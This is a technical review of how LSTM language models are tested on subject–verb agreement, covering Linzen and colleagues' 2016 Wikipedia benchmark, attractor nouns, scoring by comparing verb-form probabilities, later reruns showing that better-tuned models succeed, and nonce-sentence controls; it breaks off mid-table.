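# Subject–verb agreement tests and number units in LSTM language models

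## Subject–verb agreement, LSTM language models and how the test is scored

Subject–verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches the number, singular or plural, of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Since 2016 researchers have used this rule to test language models, systems that assign a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. Most of the early work concerned long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, a kind of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. An LSTM language model learns from plain text, without labels for subjects or plurals. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested whether such a network nevertheless picks "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Over the next three years other groups made the test stricter, and some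 searched the networks for the components that store a subject's number.

The agreement rule is small, but it depends on the sentence's structure. Linguists have long argued over whether a learner could discover this dependence from raw text without some built-in grammar.

### Agreement and sentence structure

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has two main parts, a subject phrase and a predicate. With brackets around each phrase it looks like this:

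((the keys (to the cabinet)) (are (on the table)))

In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", the head of the subject phrase, which is the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. "Cabinet" is nested inside the modifier "to the cabinet", so it does not affect the verb. But "cabinet" is right next to the verb and "keys" is three words further back, so a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would produce the incorrect "the keys to the cabinet is".

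Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. An intervening noun of the same number is not an attractor. In "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients", a Wikipedia sentence quoted by Linzen and colleagues, "soils" and "floodwaters" are both plural, so the nearest-noun rule gives the right verb without identifying the subject. A sentence can also have several attractors. "The ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive" has three ("men", "women" and "children") and still takes "is".

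An n-gram model predicts each word from a set number of preceding words, so it fails when the subject lies outside that window. English puts no limit on how far the subject can be from its verb. Linzen and colleagues give the example "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", with ten words between subject and verb.

Another pair from the same paper shows that the verb doesn't always agree with the first noun, as it has in every sentence so far. After "the toys of the boy", the next verb agrees with "toys" ("are broken"), but after "the toys that the boy", it agrees with "boy" ("likes"). The nouns and their order are the same, but changing "of" to "that" changes the structure and therefore which noun the verb agrees with. No rule that looks only at the sequence of nouns can get both right.

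Facts like these motivate the slogan "structures, not strings". Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues argue in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015) that the rules of language operate on the hierarchical arrangement of phrases and ignore word order. Their examples come from areas of grammar other than agreement. "Anybody" needs a negative word such as "not", so "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is fine. "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is bad, although "not" comes before "anybody", because "not" is inside the relative clause "I did not buy" and "anybody" is outside it. Linzen and Baroni's review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), applies the slogan to agreement, since which words are the subject depends on the structure of the sentence and not on its linear order.

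Everaert and colleagues also hold that statistical analysis of word strings fails to capture such facts. This claim is about learners as well as language, and training a network only on word strings is an obvious way to test it.

### Human agreement errors

People also make agreement errors. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) started from slips in ordinary speech, such as "The time for fun and games are over", and tried to provoke more of them in the laboratory. Forty students at Michigan State University listened to the openings of sentences, repeated each one as fast as they could and made up an ending. One set of openings covered every combination of singular and plural nouns: "the key to the cabinet", "the key to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". The key-and-cabinet examples in later studies of neural networks trace back to this set.

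The students made 63 agreement errors in 1,280 responses. Fifty came after a singular head noun followed by a plural noun, as in "the key to the cabinets are". Seven came after a plural head noun followed by a singular noun, and six came when both nouns were singular or both were plural. So human speakers find "the keys to the cabinet", the usual example in the literature on networks, easier than "the key to the cabinets".

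Bock and Miller also tested whether speakers lose track of a distant subject. They lengthened half of the openings with adjectives ("the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets"). With a singular head and a plural second noun, speakers made 25 errors after short openings and 25 after long ones. Errors depended on whether the intervening noun was singular or plural, but apparently not on the extra distance.

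The students presumably knew the rule they broke, so an occasional error after an attractor is weak evidence that a speaker or a network has no structural rule.

### Next-word prediction and perplexity

Given the words "the keys to the cabinet", a language model outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fairly high probability as the next word and "refrigerator" a very low one.

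Training requires only text. At each word, the network produces probabilities for the next one, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly to reduce this penalty. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, call this self-supervision because the correct answers come from the text itself. If the network gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", it does so because some feature of the preceding words helped to reduce the penalty on verbs during training.

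The usual measure of a language model's quality is perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts held-out text, text that it did not meet in training. For a text of N words the formula is

PP = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

that is, the Nth root of one divided by the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Lower is better. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100, as if it were choosing among a hundred equally likely words at each step. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, accordingly describes perplexity as a weighted average branching factor.

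Perplexity averages over every word, so errors in agreement barely affect it, and agreement needs a separate test. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one word in a thousand is a verb after an attractor, and that a fault in the model halves the probability of the right form each time. Perplexity would rise only from 100 to about 100.07, even though the model could be failing every hard item. Linzen and colleagues make the general point that most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model with a flawed rule can still do well on a random sample of text.

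### Simple recurrent networks and Elman's miniature language

The LSTM had a plainer predecessor. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, explored networks that feed their internal state back to themselves, so that what came earlier can influence what comes next. In the simple recurrent network the update is

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers representing the current word, and hₜ₋₁ is the network's internal state after the previous word. U and W are tables of learned weights, and g is a function that typically maps each result into a fixed range. A further step turns hₜ into probabilities for the next word. Everything the network retains about the sentence has to fit into hₜ, and the network recomputes all of hₜ at every word.

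Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, tested such a network on agreement twenty-five years before the Wikipedia studies. He wrote a grammar for a miniature language of 23 items: nouns, verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. The grammar allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code, so the code for "boys" did not mark it as plural or link it to "boy". The network's task was to predict the next word.

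When Elman trained the network on the full range of sentences from the start, it did not learn the task. He then trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, with no relative clauses in the first phase and complex sentences making up 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent of the later ones. This worked. After "boys who Mary chases", the network's predictions favoured verbs that agree with "boys", despite the singular noun and singular verb in between. (Later researchers, as Linzen and colleagues note, have questioned some of the conclusions that Elman drew about the conditions for learning.)

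Elman also reduced the activity of the network's 70 hidden units to its main dimensions of variation and traced two sentences along one of them. The activity for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" differed through the relative clause and converged at the main verb, as expected if the network stores the subject's number until that verb. The encoding degraded after about three levels of embedding.

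The result was encouraging, but the language was tiny, and by the last phase three-quarters of the sentences were complex. Hard examples are much rarer in ordinary text, where the network must also learn how tens of thousands of other words behave.

### The LSTM update, step by step

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997, and later researchers added one of its three gates, the forget gate. An LSTM layer consists of units, and each unit has its own memory value, the cell state, along with its own gates. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the standard rules in two lines:

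Cₜ = fₜ ∘ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(Cₜ)

The sign ∘ means that each unit multiplies its own values together, without mixing in those of its neighbours. The three gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at every word from that word and its own previous output. For a single unit the steps are these:

1. The forget gate fₜ multiplies the old cell state Cₜ₋₁. Near 1 it keeps the stored value, and near 0 it erases it.
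2. The network computes a candidate C̃ₜ, a number between −1 and 1 that represents what the current word might contribute.
3. The input gate iₜ multiplies the candidate. Near 1 it lets the new information in, and near 0 it keeps it out.
4. The sum of the two products becomes the new cell state Cₜ.
5. The function tanh squeezes Cₜ into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result the unit passes on as hₜ.

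A hypothetical unit with invented numbers shows how this could solve the agreement problem. Its positive values stand for plural and its negative values for singular. Its gates take their extreme values, which real gates only approach.

| Word read | Forget gate fₜ | Input gate iₜ | Candidate C̃ₜ | Cell state Cₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
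| cabinet | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

At "cabinet" the candidate is singular, but the input gate is shut, so the stored plural value stays in the cell. If the output gate now opens fully, the unit outputs tanh(0.9), about 0.72, which the next layer can use to raise the probability of plural verbs. The forget gate has to stay close to 1 throughout. If it were 0.5 for the last three words, the stored 0.9 would shrink to about 0.11.

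The same equations can just as easily implement the nearest-noun rule. If the input gate is open and the forget gate is shut at "cabinet", the cell state becomes −0.9 and the unit favours "is". The architecture makes a long memory possible, but the gates determine whether that memory holds the subject or the latest noun. An input gate that stays shut at "boy" in "the toys of the boy" but opens at "boy" in "the toys that the boy" has to depend on something that distinguishes the two structures.

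Simple recurrent networks can also carry number across a gap, as Elman's did, but LSTMs learn to do so more easily. In a simple network, the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many words, a problem known as vanishing gradients. Rudzicz, in the course module *M49*, attributes the LSTM's advantage to the addition in the cell-state update, which gives the signal a more direct path. LSTMs were moderately better at agreement. When Linzen and colleagues trained both kinds of network directly to predict a verb's number, the simple one made about twice as many errors.

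### How one item is scored

To score an item, researchers feed the language model the words before the verb, the prefix, and read off two numbers from its output: the probability of the correct verb form and the probability of the incorrect one. With "the keys to the cabinet" as the prefix, the answer counts as right if

P(are | prefix) > P(is | prefix)

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.01. (These figures and those that follow are invented.) The model gets the item right, even though it puts 96 per cent of its probability on other words. Most of those words, such as "were", "had", "in" and "that", could reasonably come next, and none of them affects the choice between "is" and "are".

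Rarer verbs get even lower probabilities. After "the pilots near the tower", a model might give "kneel" a probability of 0.000006 and "kneels" 0.000002. Few sentences go on to mention kneeling, so both are below the 0.00002 that each word would get if a model with a 50,000-word vocabulary spread its probability evenly. The item still counts as correct because the plural is three times as likely as the singular, just as "are" was three times as likely as "is". The test compares two forms of the same verb, so the result depends on the verb's form and not on how predictable the verb is.

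Accuracy is the share of items on which the model gives the correct form the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The size of the difference doesn't affect the score. Word frequency can still bias the results. Lakretz and colleagues point out that the English plural form is nearly always the more frequent one, because "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". A model that had lost track of the subject could still get plural items right by favouring the more frequent form, so a careful test includes singular subjects as well as plural ones.

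As an alternative, Linzen and colleagues considered comparing the total probability of all plural verbs with that of all singular verbs, but decided against it because so many English words can be either nouns or verbs. They also trained some networks on the number prediction task, which is predicting from the words before a verb whether it will be singular or plural, and gave them the correct answer for each training example. Those networks' scores show what an LSTM can learn when explicitly trained on agreement, whereas comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" in a language model shows what it learns without that training.

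A different procedure compares the probabilities of whole sentences. A language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The product shrinks quickly as words are added. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food" using a model that looks back only one word. No cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because a long grammatical sentence can have a lower probability than a short ungrammatical one. The comparison is therefore informative only when the two sentences are identical except for the feature being tested.

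Scoring at the verb and scoring the whole sentence can give different results even for a matched pair, such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The words before the verb are identical and contribute equally, but the words after it can contribute differently. Suppose "are" and "is" have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, as before, and the model gives "on the table" a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.004 after "is". From the verb onwards, the grammatical sentence then has a probability of 0.00003 and the ungrammatical one 0.00004, so the model passes the test when scored at the verb but fails when scored on the whole sentence. Scoring at the verb isolates agreement better, but whole-sentence scoring is useful when the two versions do not differ at a single word that follows the same prefix.

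### Right answers and the route to them

Agreement tests address whether the network reliably gives the right answer, even when attractors are present, and whether it does so by tracking sentence structure. A network that tracks structure would store the number of "keys" because "keys" heads the subject. It could instead use a shortcut, a rule that ignores structure but often gives the right answer.

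A high score can establish that a model is accurate without showing how it gets the answers right. Linzen and Baroni observe that in most English sentences the head of the subject is also the last noun before the verb, so agreeing with the nearest noun is usually enough. Sentences like "the keys to the cabinet" rule out that shortcut, but a model could still get them right by agreeing with the first noun. Sentences like "the toys that the boy likes" rule out that rule too, though a sceptic can then propose a more elaborate one. Better test sentences narrow the options, and evidence from inside the network can narrow them further. In 2016, though, the argument was still about accuracy, because Linzen and colleagues found that language models often chose the wrong verb when an attractor intervened.

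## Tests on sentences taken from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues first tested whether an LSTM could learn agreement from ordinary text when given the right answer for every training example. They then reduced this help in stages until the network had only next-word prediction to learn from. At that last stage the error rate rose sharply, and they concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. Within two years, other groups got good results on the same test sentences with language models of the same kind.

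### Building the test from a corpus

Linzen and colleagues searched English Wikipedia for sentences of fewer than 50 words with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb. The correct answer is the number of the verb that came next, so if the sentence continued with "are", the answer is plural. Examples are easy to make because nobody has to identify the subject, and the search produced about 1.35 million of them.

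The networks were trained on 9 per cent of the sentences, about 121,500. Another 1 per cent was used to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 1.21 million formed the test set. Some constructions are so rare that only a very large test set contains enough of them. An automatic parser, a program that works out which word depends on which, sorted the test sentences by the nouns between subject and verb. The networks did not receive the parser's output.

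The LSTM was small even for 2016, with 50 units and 50 adjustable values to represent each word. Its vocabulary held the 10,000 most frequent words, and part-of-speech tags replaced all rarer words. These tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so they gave the network the grammatical number of 7.1 per cent of subjects. The network had to learn the number of all other nouns from their use in the text, because each word entered as an arbitrary code with no visible "-s".

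Linzen and colleagues trained this architecture in four ways:

| Training objective | What the network reads | What it learns to give | Errors on all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The words before the verb, and the verb in its singular form | Singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | A whole sentence | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
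| Language modelling | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

The verb inflection task also gives the network the verb, whose meaning can help identify the subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", the network can use "eat" to rule out "capital" as the subject because capitals do not eat. For grammaticality judgment, the researchers flipped the number of the verb in half of the training sentences and told the network only whether each sentence was grammatical, without marking the verb. The language model got no grammatical information beyond the tags for rare words, and the researchers scored it at the verb.

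They also trained two baselines on number prediction using only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. One baseline received only common nouns, and the other also received pronouns and proper names. Without words such as "of", "that" and "who", these networks had almost no information about sentence structure, so their scores measure how well a network can predict number from the sequence of nouns alone.

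### Attractor counts and the last-noun rule

It can go a long way, because attractors are rare. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, counted them in the test set:

| Attractors between subject and verb | Test items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% |
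| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 159 | 0.01% |

Only 64,750 of the 1,211,080 items, or 5.3 per cent, contain an attractor. A model that always made the verb agree with the last noun before it would go wrong only when that noun was an attractor, so it would err on at most about 5 per cent of items without identifying any subjects. The noun-only baselines had similar error rates, 4.2 per cent for common nouns and 4.5 per cent for all nouns.

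Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about structure. The language model's error rate of 6.78 per cent, though low, is higher than the crude rule's. The 0.83 per cent error rate for number prediction does not show how well the network does on the one item in twenty where the rule fails.

### Results with direct supervision

When no noun came between subject and verb, the number prediction network's error rate hardly rose as the distance between them grew to 15 words, even though distances of 0 or 1 word are by far the most common in the corpus. The students in Bock and Miller's experiments did not make more errors with extra distance either.

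Intervening nouns had a larger effect. With a singular subject, the error rate was 0.4 per cent when no noun intervened, 0.7 per cent when the last intervening noun was also singular, and 6.5 per cent when it was plural. With a plural subject, the rate was 1 per cent when no noun intervened, 1.4 per cent when the last intervening noun was also plural, and 5.4 per cent when it was singular. People make far more errors when a plural noun follows a singular subject than in the reverse case, but the LSTM showed only a slight difference in that direction.

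The full network's error rate of 6.5 per cent is still good for items whose last intervening noun was an attractor, because the last-noun rule would get all of them wrong. The noun-only baselines failed on 46.4 and 40 per cent of these items, so the full network must have been getting useful information from the words between the nouns. Always answering "singular" would give 32 per cent errors over the whole corpus.

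The network's error rate rose slowly with the number of attractors. For a cleaner comparison, Linzen and colleagues used only sentences in which all the intervening nouns had the same number as one another, such as "The roses in the vase by the door are red". With four attractors, the network erred on 17.6 per cent of items, while the noun-only baselines' error rate reached 84 per cent.

Relative clauses were harder for the network than other modifiers. Among sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause, 9.9 per cent with a relative clause that opens with a word like "that", and 25 per cent when this word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". In that sentence, "article" is the subject of its own verb, "lists", and only the word order shows that a new clause has begun. The network relied heavily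 on small grammatical words to find clause boundaries.

The network also distinguished "of" phrases from relative clauses in a small set of constructed sentence openings. Linzen and colleagues wrote 80 of these, following the patterns "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy", and the network predicted the correct verb number for all 40 with "of" and 37 of the 40 with "that". But the distinction was fragile. After "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the network wrongly predicted a plural verb, as though its memory no longer held the relative clause.

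Some mistakes had little to do with attractors. Linzen and colleagues read 200 of the 8,890 items that most of their 20 training runs got wrong. In "Conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", the network predicted a singular verb, apparently because it treated "conservation" as the head of the compound. It predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun. The researchers suspect that the network treated "drives" as a plural noun, which it can be in other sentences.

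Training only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb reduced the error rate from 4.1 to 3.0 per cent for sentences with one attractor, and slightly reduced it for those with more. It also made the grammaticality network slightly worse, so it remained unclear whether extra hard examples helped.

### Results with next-word prediction alone

The language model made eight times as many errors overall as the number prediction network. It was wrong on 32.6 per cent of a sample of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues published the other error rates only as a chart, from which Kuncoro (2022), in *Scalable Syntactic Inductive Biases for Neural Language Models*, read rates of about 50, 65 and 70 per cent for two, three and four attractors.

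The network was wrong 70 per cent of the time. If it had lost the subject's number and guessed, it would have been wrong only about half the time, so it must have been taking the verb's number from the attractors, at least much of the time.

The comparison was arguably unfair to the language model, which had to predict a distribution over 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used for a yes-or-no decision. To address this, Linzen and colleagues tested one of the strongest language models of the day, a publicly released LSTM from Google. It had two layers of 8,192 units each, 1.04 billion weights and a vocabulary of 800,000 words, and was trained on a corpus of a billion words. Each sentence took about five seconds to test, so they drew a random sample of 500 sentences for each number of attractors.

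On sentences with one attractor, the Google model was wrong 28.5 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the 50-unit model, at 32.6 per cent. Additional attractors raised its error rate less than the small model's, but with four attractors it was still wrong more often than a rule of always answering "singular".

Size and data did not seem to be the problem. Linzen and colleagues concluded that the language modelling objective "is not by itself sufficient" for learning such dependencies, and they recommended adding direct grammatical supervision when a system needs to capture them. They added that an LSTM is a less plausible model of how children acquire language if it needs explicit supervision to learn agreement.

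The evidence for this conclusion was weaker than the evidence about supervised networks. The researchers trained the number prediction network 20 times but trained their language model, which was slower to train, only once. Their argument that size did not matter depended on the Google model, which differed from their small one in training text, vocabulary and almost every other way.

### Larger corpora and new language models

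Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, used about 24 million agreement cases from Wikipedia. Their test was also less selective, because it included sentences that mixed agreeing and non-agreeing nouns before the verb. Most of their experiments used networks trained directly to predict the verb's number. They started from an LSTM with one layer of 150 units and changed one setting at a time.

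Increasing the number of units from 50 to 150 improved performance, as did increasing it from 150 to 450, but 1,350 units brought only a small further gain. A second layer helped marginally. Training on half of the corpus was clearly better than training on a tenth, but training on nine-tenths made little further difference. No single change had a dramatic effect, though Bernardy and Lappin found the total effect of choosing good settings "quite significant".

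Bernardy and Lappin found that accuracy fell when tags replaced all but the 100 most common words, and that the LSTM did best with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. This surprised them, because they had expected the tags to make agreement easier to learn by marking grammatical number explicitly and removing irrelevant meaning. They inferred that these networks learn agreement from detailed information about individual words, possibly including their meanings. This raised a doubt about the whole method, because a network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right by associating barking with dogs, and it led other researchers to test nonce sentences.

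Bernardy and Lappin's language model, with two layers of 1,200 units, used the 100-word vocabulary. When they compared the total probability of all singular verbs with that of all plural verbs, it did about as well as the small language model of 2016. When they instead compared the probabilities of the two forms of the actual verb, as Linzen and colleagues had done, it beat both 2016 language models by a wide margin but scored below their best supervised LSTM.

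This was the first, weak sign that the negative conclusion might be wrong. Tags that mark number had replaced nearly all nouns and verbs, so the network did not have to learn from usage which words were plural. Bernardy and Lappin acknowledge that the small vocabulary introduced an element of supervision, and they describe their findings as broadly compatible with the 2016 results.

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which Linzen co-authored, presented a much clearer challenge. Most of the paper concerns new test sentences in four languages, but the group also ran their English language model on the 2016 test set. They had trained LSTMs with 200 or 650 units on a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia, using a range of settings, and picked a typical model from the five with the lowest perplexity.

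They drew 2,000 sentences for each of zero, one and two attractors from the 2016 test set, and kept all the usable sentences with three attractors (1,329) and four (347). They used only sentences in which their model's vocabulary covered every word between the subject and the verb. They also removed 187 test sentences that appeared in the training data, since both groups had taken their text from Wikipedia.

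The new language model, trained without grammatical labels, did far better than the Google model had done in 2016. It came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on number prediction, with the right answer given for every training example. The new model had a 50,000-word vocabulary and a single "unknown" symbol for all rarer words, so part-of-speech tags could not have helped it.

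Compared with the 50-unit language model, the new one had more units, a larger vocabulary, roughly 25 times as much training text and better-tuned settings, so the experiment did not show which of these differences explained its better results. Gulordava and colleagues stress the importance of careful tuning but leave the question to further study.

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, removed two of these differences by keeping the 2016 data and the 10,000-word vocabulary. They searched for the best settings among LSTMs with two to four layers and 128 to 512 units. Their language model, too, was more accurate than the 2016 model and, more surprisingly, than an LSTM that they trained explicitly on number prediction. Linzen and colleagues had found the reverse. So neither a bigger corpus nor explicit supervision was necessary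 for good results.

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues described the findings of Linzen's group and of Bernardy and Lappin as mixed. They credited Gulordava's and Kuncoro's groups with robustly establishing the positive result.

### Capacity and the character-level model

Kuncoro and colleagues made the most direct attempt to explain the discrepancy. They used the original training and test split, with about 3.2 million words of training text, and trained one-layer LSTM language models of different sizes while keeping the other settings the same. They also ran the released Google model again and added a language model that reads and predicts single characters. Kuncoro gives the error rates in full:

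| Language model | No attractors | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 6.8% | 32.6% | about 50% | about 65% | about 70% |
| 50 units | 2.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| 150 units | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| 250 units | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| 350 units | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Google model, second run | 2.8% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
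| Character-level model | 1.2% | 5.5% | 11.8% | 20.4% | 27.8% |

(The slides for the 2018 paper give slightly different figures for 350 units: 5.8, 9.6 and 14.1 per cent with two, three and four attractors.)

Capacity, the amount that a network can store and compute, clearly matters for hard items. With four attractors, going from 50 to 150 units halved the error rate, and 350 units brought it down to 13.8 per cent, which was hardly better than with 250. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) later varied both the layer size and the training data of LSTMs, and similarly found that extra capacity did not consistently help on constructed sentences beyond a minimum threshold.

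These improvements barely show in averages. Perplexity differed by only about 10 per cent between the 50-unit and 150-unit models. Weighting the error rates in the table by the attractor counts gives an overall error rate of about 2.8 per cent for 50 units and 1.4 per cent for 350. On sentences with four attractors, however, the same two models differ by 21 percentage points.

The character-level model shows that capacity alone is not enough. It had 27 million adjustable weights and followed a design that had set the state of the art on another benchmark. Its input also included the "-s" on plural nouns, which the word-level models' input did not. It matched the best word-level model on sentences without attractors, but made twice as many errors on sentences with four. Jia (2019), in a reading-group post that shares the paper's title, attributes this to distance, since a subject only ten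 words back can be fifty or more characters away, and the network has to carry the subject's number across all of them.

### Tuning, training text and the second run of the Google model

The abstract of the 2018 paper states that LSTMs learn these dependencies "provided they have enough capacity", but the paper's own 50-unit model suggests that capacity explains only part of the improvement. This model had the same size, training text and vocabulary as the 2016 language model, yet its error rate on items with one attractor was 8.0 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for the older model. Increasing the size to 350 units lowered the rate by only another 5 percentage points, so more than four-fifths of the improvement on these items came from something other than size. For four attractors the share was about three-fifths, and the 50-unit model was still slightly worse than always answering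 "singular". A small network can handle the common hard cases, but the rarest ones seem to require more units.

The remaining difference between the two 50-unit models must come mainly from how the researchers trained them. Kuncoro and colleagues chose their settings by a systematic search. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one part, and they reduced the size of the weight adjustments step by step after the tenth pass through the data. Linzen and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, Adam, and do not report a systematic search for their language model.

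Performance on easy items also suggests that the 2016 model was poorly trained. Its overall error rate was 6.78 per cent, and items with attractors can account for only about 2 percentage points of that. It must therefore have been wrong on roughly 5 per cent of the sentences without attractors, about twice the rate of the later 50-unit model. (Kuncoro's table gives 6.8 per cent for these sentences, but that is apparently the overall figure.) A network that had learned only to copy the number of the last noun should do well on sentences without attractors, so this model had trouble with agreement in general.

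Nobody has isolated the setting responsible. Tran and colleagues suspected better optimisation together with weight sharing, in which a network uses the same table of numbers to read words and to predict them, but they did not test either idea. They also used Adam and got good results, so the choice of algorithm alone cannot be responsible. Weight sharing in its plain form requires word representations as long as the layer's output. The 350-unit models of Kuncoro and colleagues did well with representations of only 50 numbers, so weight sharing cannot be essential.

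These reruns allow a fairer comparison between word prediction and direct supervision. With 50 units, the better-trained language model made errors on 8.0 per cent of items with one attractor and 34.7 per cent of those with four. The 2016 number prediction network had error rates of 4.1 and 17.6 per cent, about half as high. A language model with 350 units made fewer errors than that supervised network, although it was trained without labels for the verb's number. These results support the claim by Linzen and colleagues that direct supervision makes agreement easier to learn, but contradict their claim that an LSTM needs it.

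Kuncoro and colleagues list the domain of the training text as a further factor. The Google model learned mostly from news, and it did worse on Wikipedia sentences than a 150-unit model trained on Wikipedia, despite being much larger and having 300 times as much training text. A mismatch between news and encyclopedia prose would produce this result. But the smaller model also received tags marking number in place of rare words, while the Google model had to process the rare words themselves, and this difference could matter too. A proper test of domain would train the same network on equal amounts of news and Wikipedia text with the same vocabulary, and none of these studies did that.

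In 2016 the Google model erred on 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor, but when Kuncoro and colleagues ran it again, it erred on 8.0 per cent. Both groups used the released model without further training, so capacity, tuning and domain cannot explain the change. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the margin of error for a sample of 500 sentences is only about 4 points. The groups must have differed in how they selected the sentences, prepared them for the model or computed the scores. The second run weakens the main 2016 argument against blaming the small language model, because by the later figures a large language model was already fairly good at agreement.

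## Controls for meaning and for word position

By 2018, several LSTM language models chose the right verb form in most of the hard Wikipedia sentences. They could have done so without using sentence structure. They might have relied on meaning, for example by linking "bark" to "dogs", or matched the verb's number to that of a noun in a particular position, such as the first noun, which is often the subject.

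Meaning and word position need separate controls. Replacing the original words with random ones removes cues from meaning but keeps the pattern of singular and plural nouns, so a network that matches the verb's number to the first noun would do as well on nonsense as on ordinary text.

### Nonce sentences in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues, whose English model did very well on the 2016 test set, devoted most of their paper to controlling for meaning. They took their sentences from Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with each word's part of speech and the word it depends on.

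A program searched for pairs of words with a direct dependency, such as a subject and its verb, and at least three other words in between. It grouped the pairs into constructions by the parts of speech of the two words and the main words separating them. The noun–verb–verb construction, for example, includes both "girl the boys like is" and "girls who stayed at home were". The researchers kept a construction only if the two words had the same number in every annotated instance and there were at least ten singular and ten plural instances. The first condition excluded verb–object pairs, for example, because a singular verb can take a plural object.

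The search found 8 constructions in Italian, 18 in Hebrew and 21 in Russian, but only 2 in English, where few words show their number. One English construction was subject–verb agreement across an embedded clause. The other was agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction, as in "It presents the case for marriage equality and states", where "states" has to match "presents". Some constructions in the other languages did not involve verbs, since adjectives in those languages agree with nouns. Russian had no subject–verb construction because its word order is flexible, so a noun before a verb is not necessarily the subject.

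For each original sentence, Gulordava and colleagues generated nine nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, proper name and numeral with a random word of the same part of speech and the same grammatical form. Function words such as "the", "for" and "and" stayed as they were. The example above became:

"It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds"

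Here the model has to give "finds" a higher probability than "find", and the meanings of the other words, such as "shuttle" and "insurance", don't help. The procedure matched words only by grammatical form, so it produced odd combinations such as "stays the shuttle". To limit ambiguity, the researchers excluded words that appeared as a different part of speech more than a tenth of the time. In nonce sentences, the model's top prediction was usually a plausible, frequent word and never either form of the verb, but the test compares only the two forms.

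### Accuracy on original and nonce sentences

Gulordava and colleagues compared their LSTMs with three baselines. The unigram baseline always picks the more frequent of the two forms in the training text. The 5-gram model uses counts of five-word sequences. The 5-gram LSTM is a neural network limited to five words at a time, but it can generalise from one word to similar ones. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The figures for both kinds of LSTM are averages over the five models with the lowest perplexity.

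| Language | Test sentences | Unigram | 5-gram counts | 5-gram LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Original (119 sentences) | 54.6 | 63.9 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
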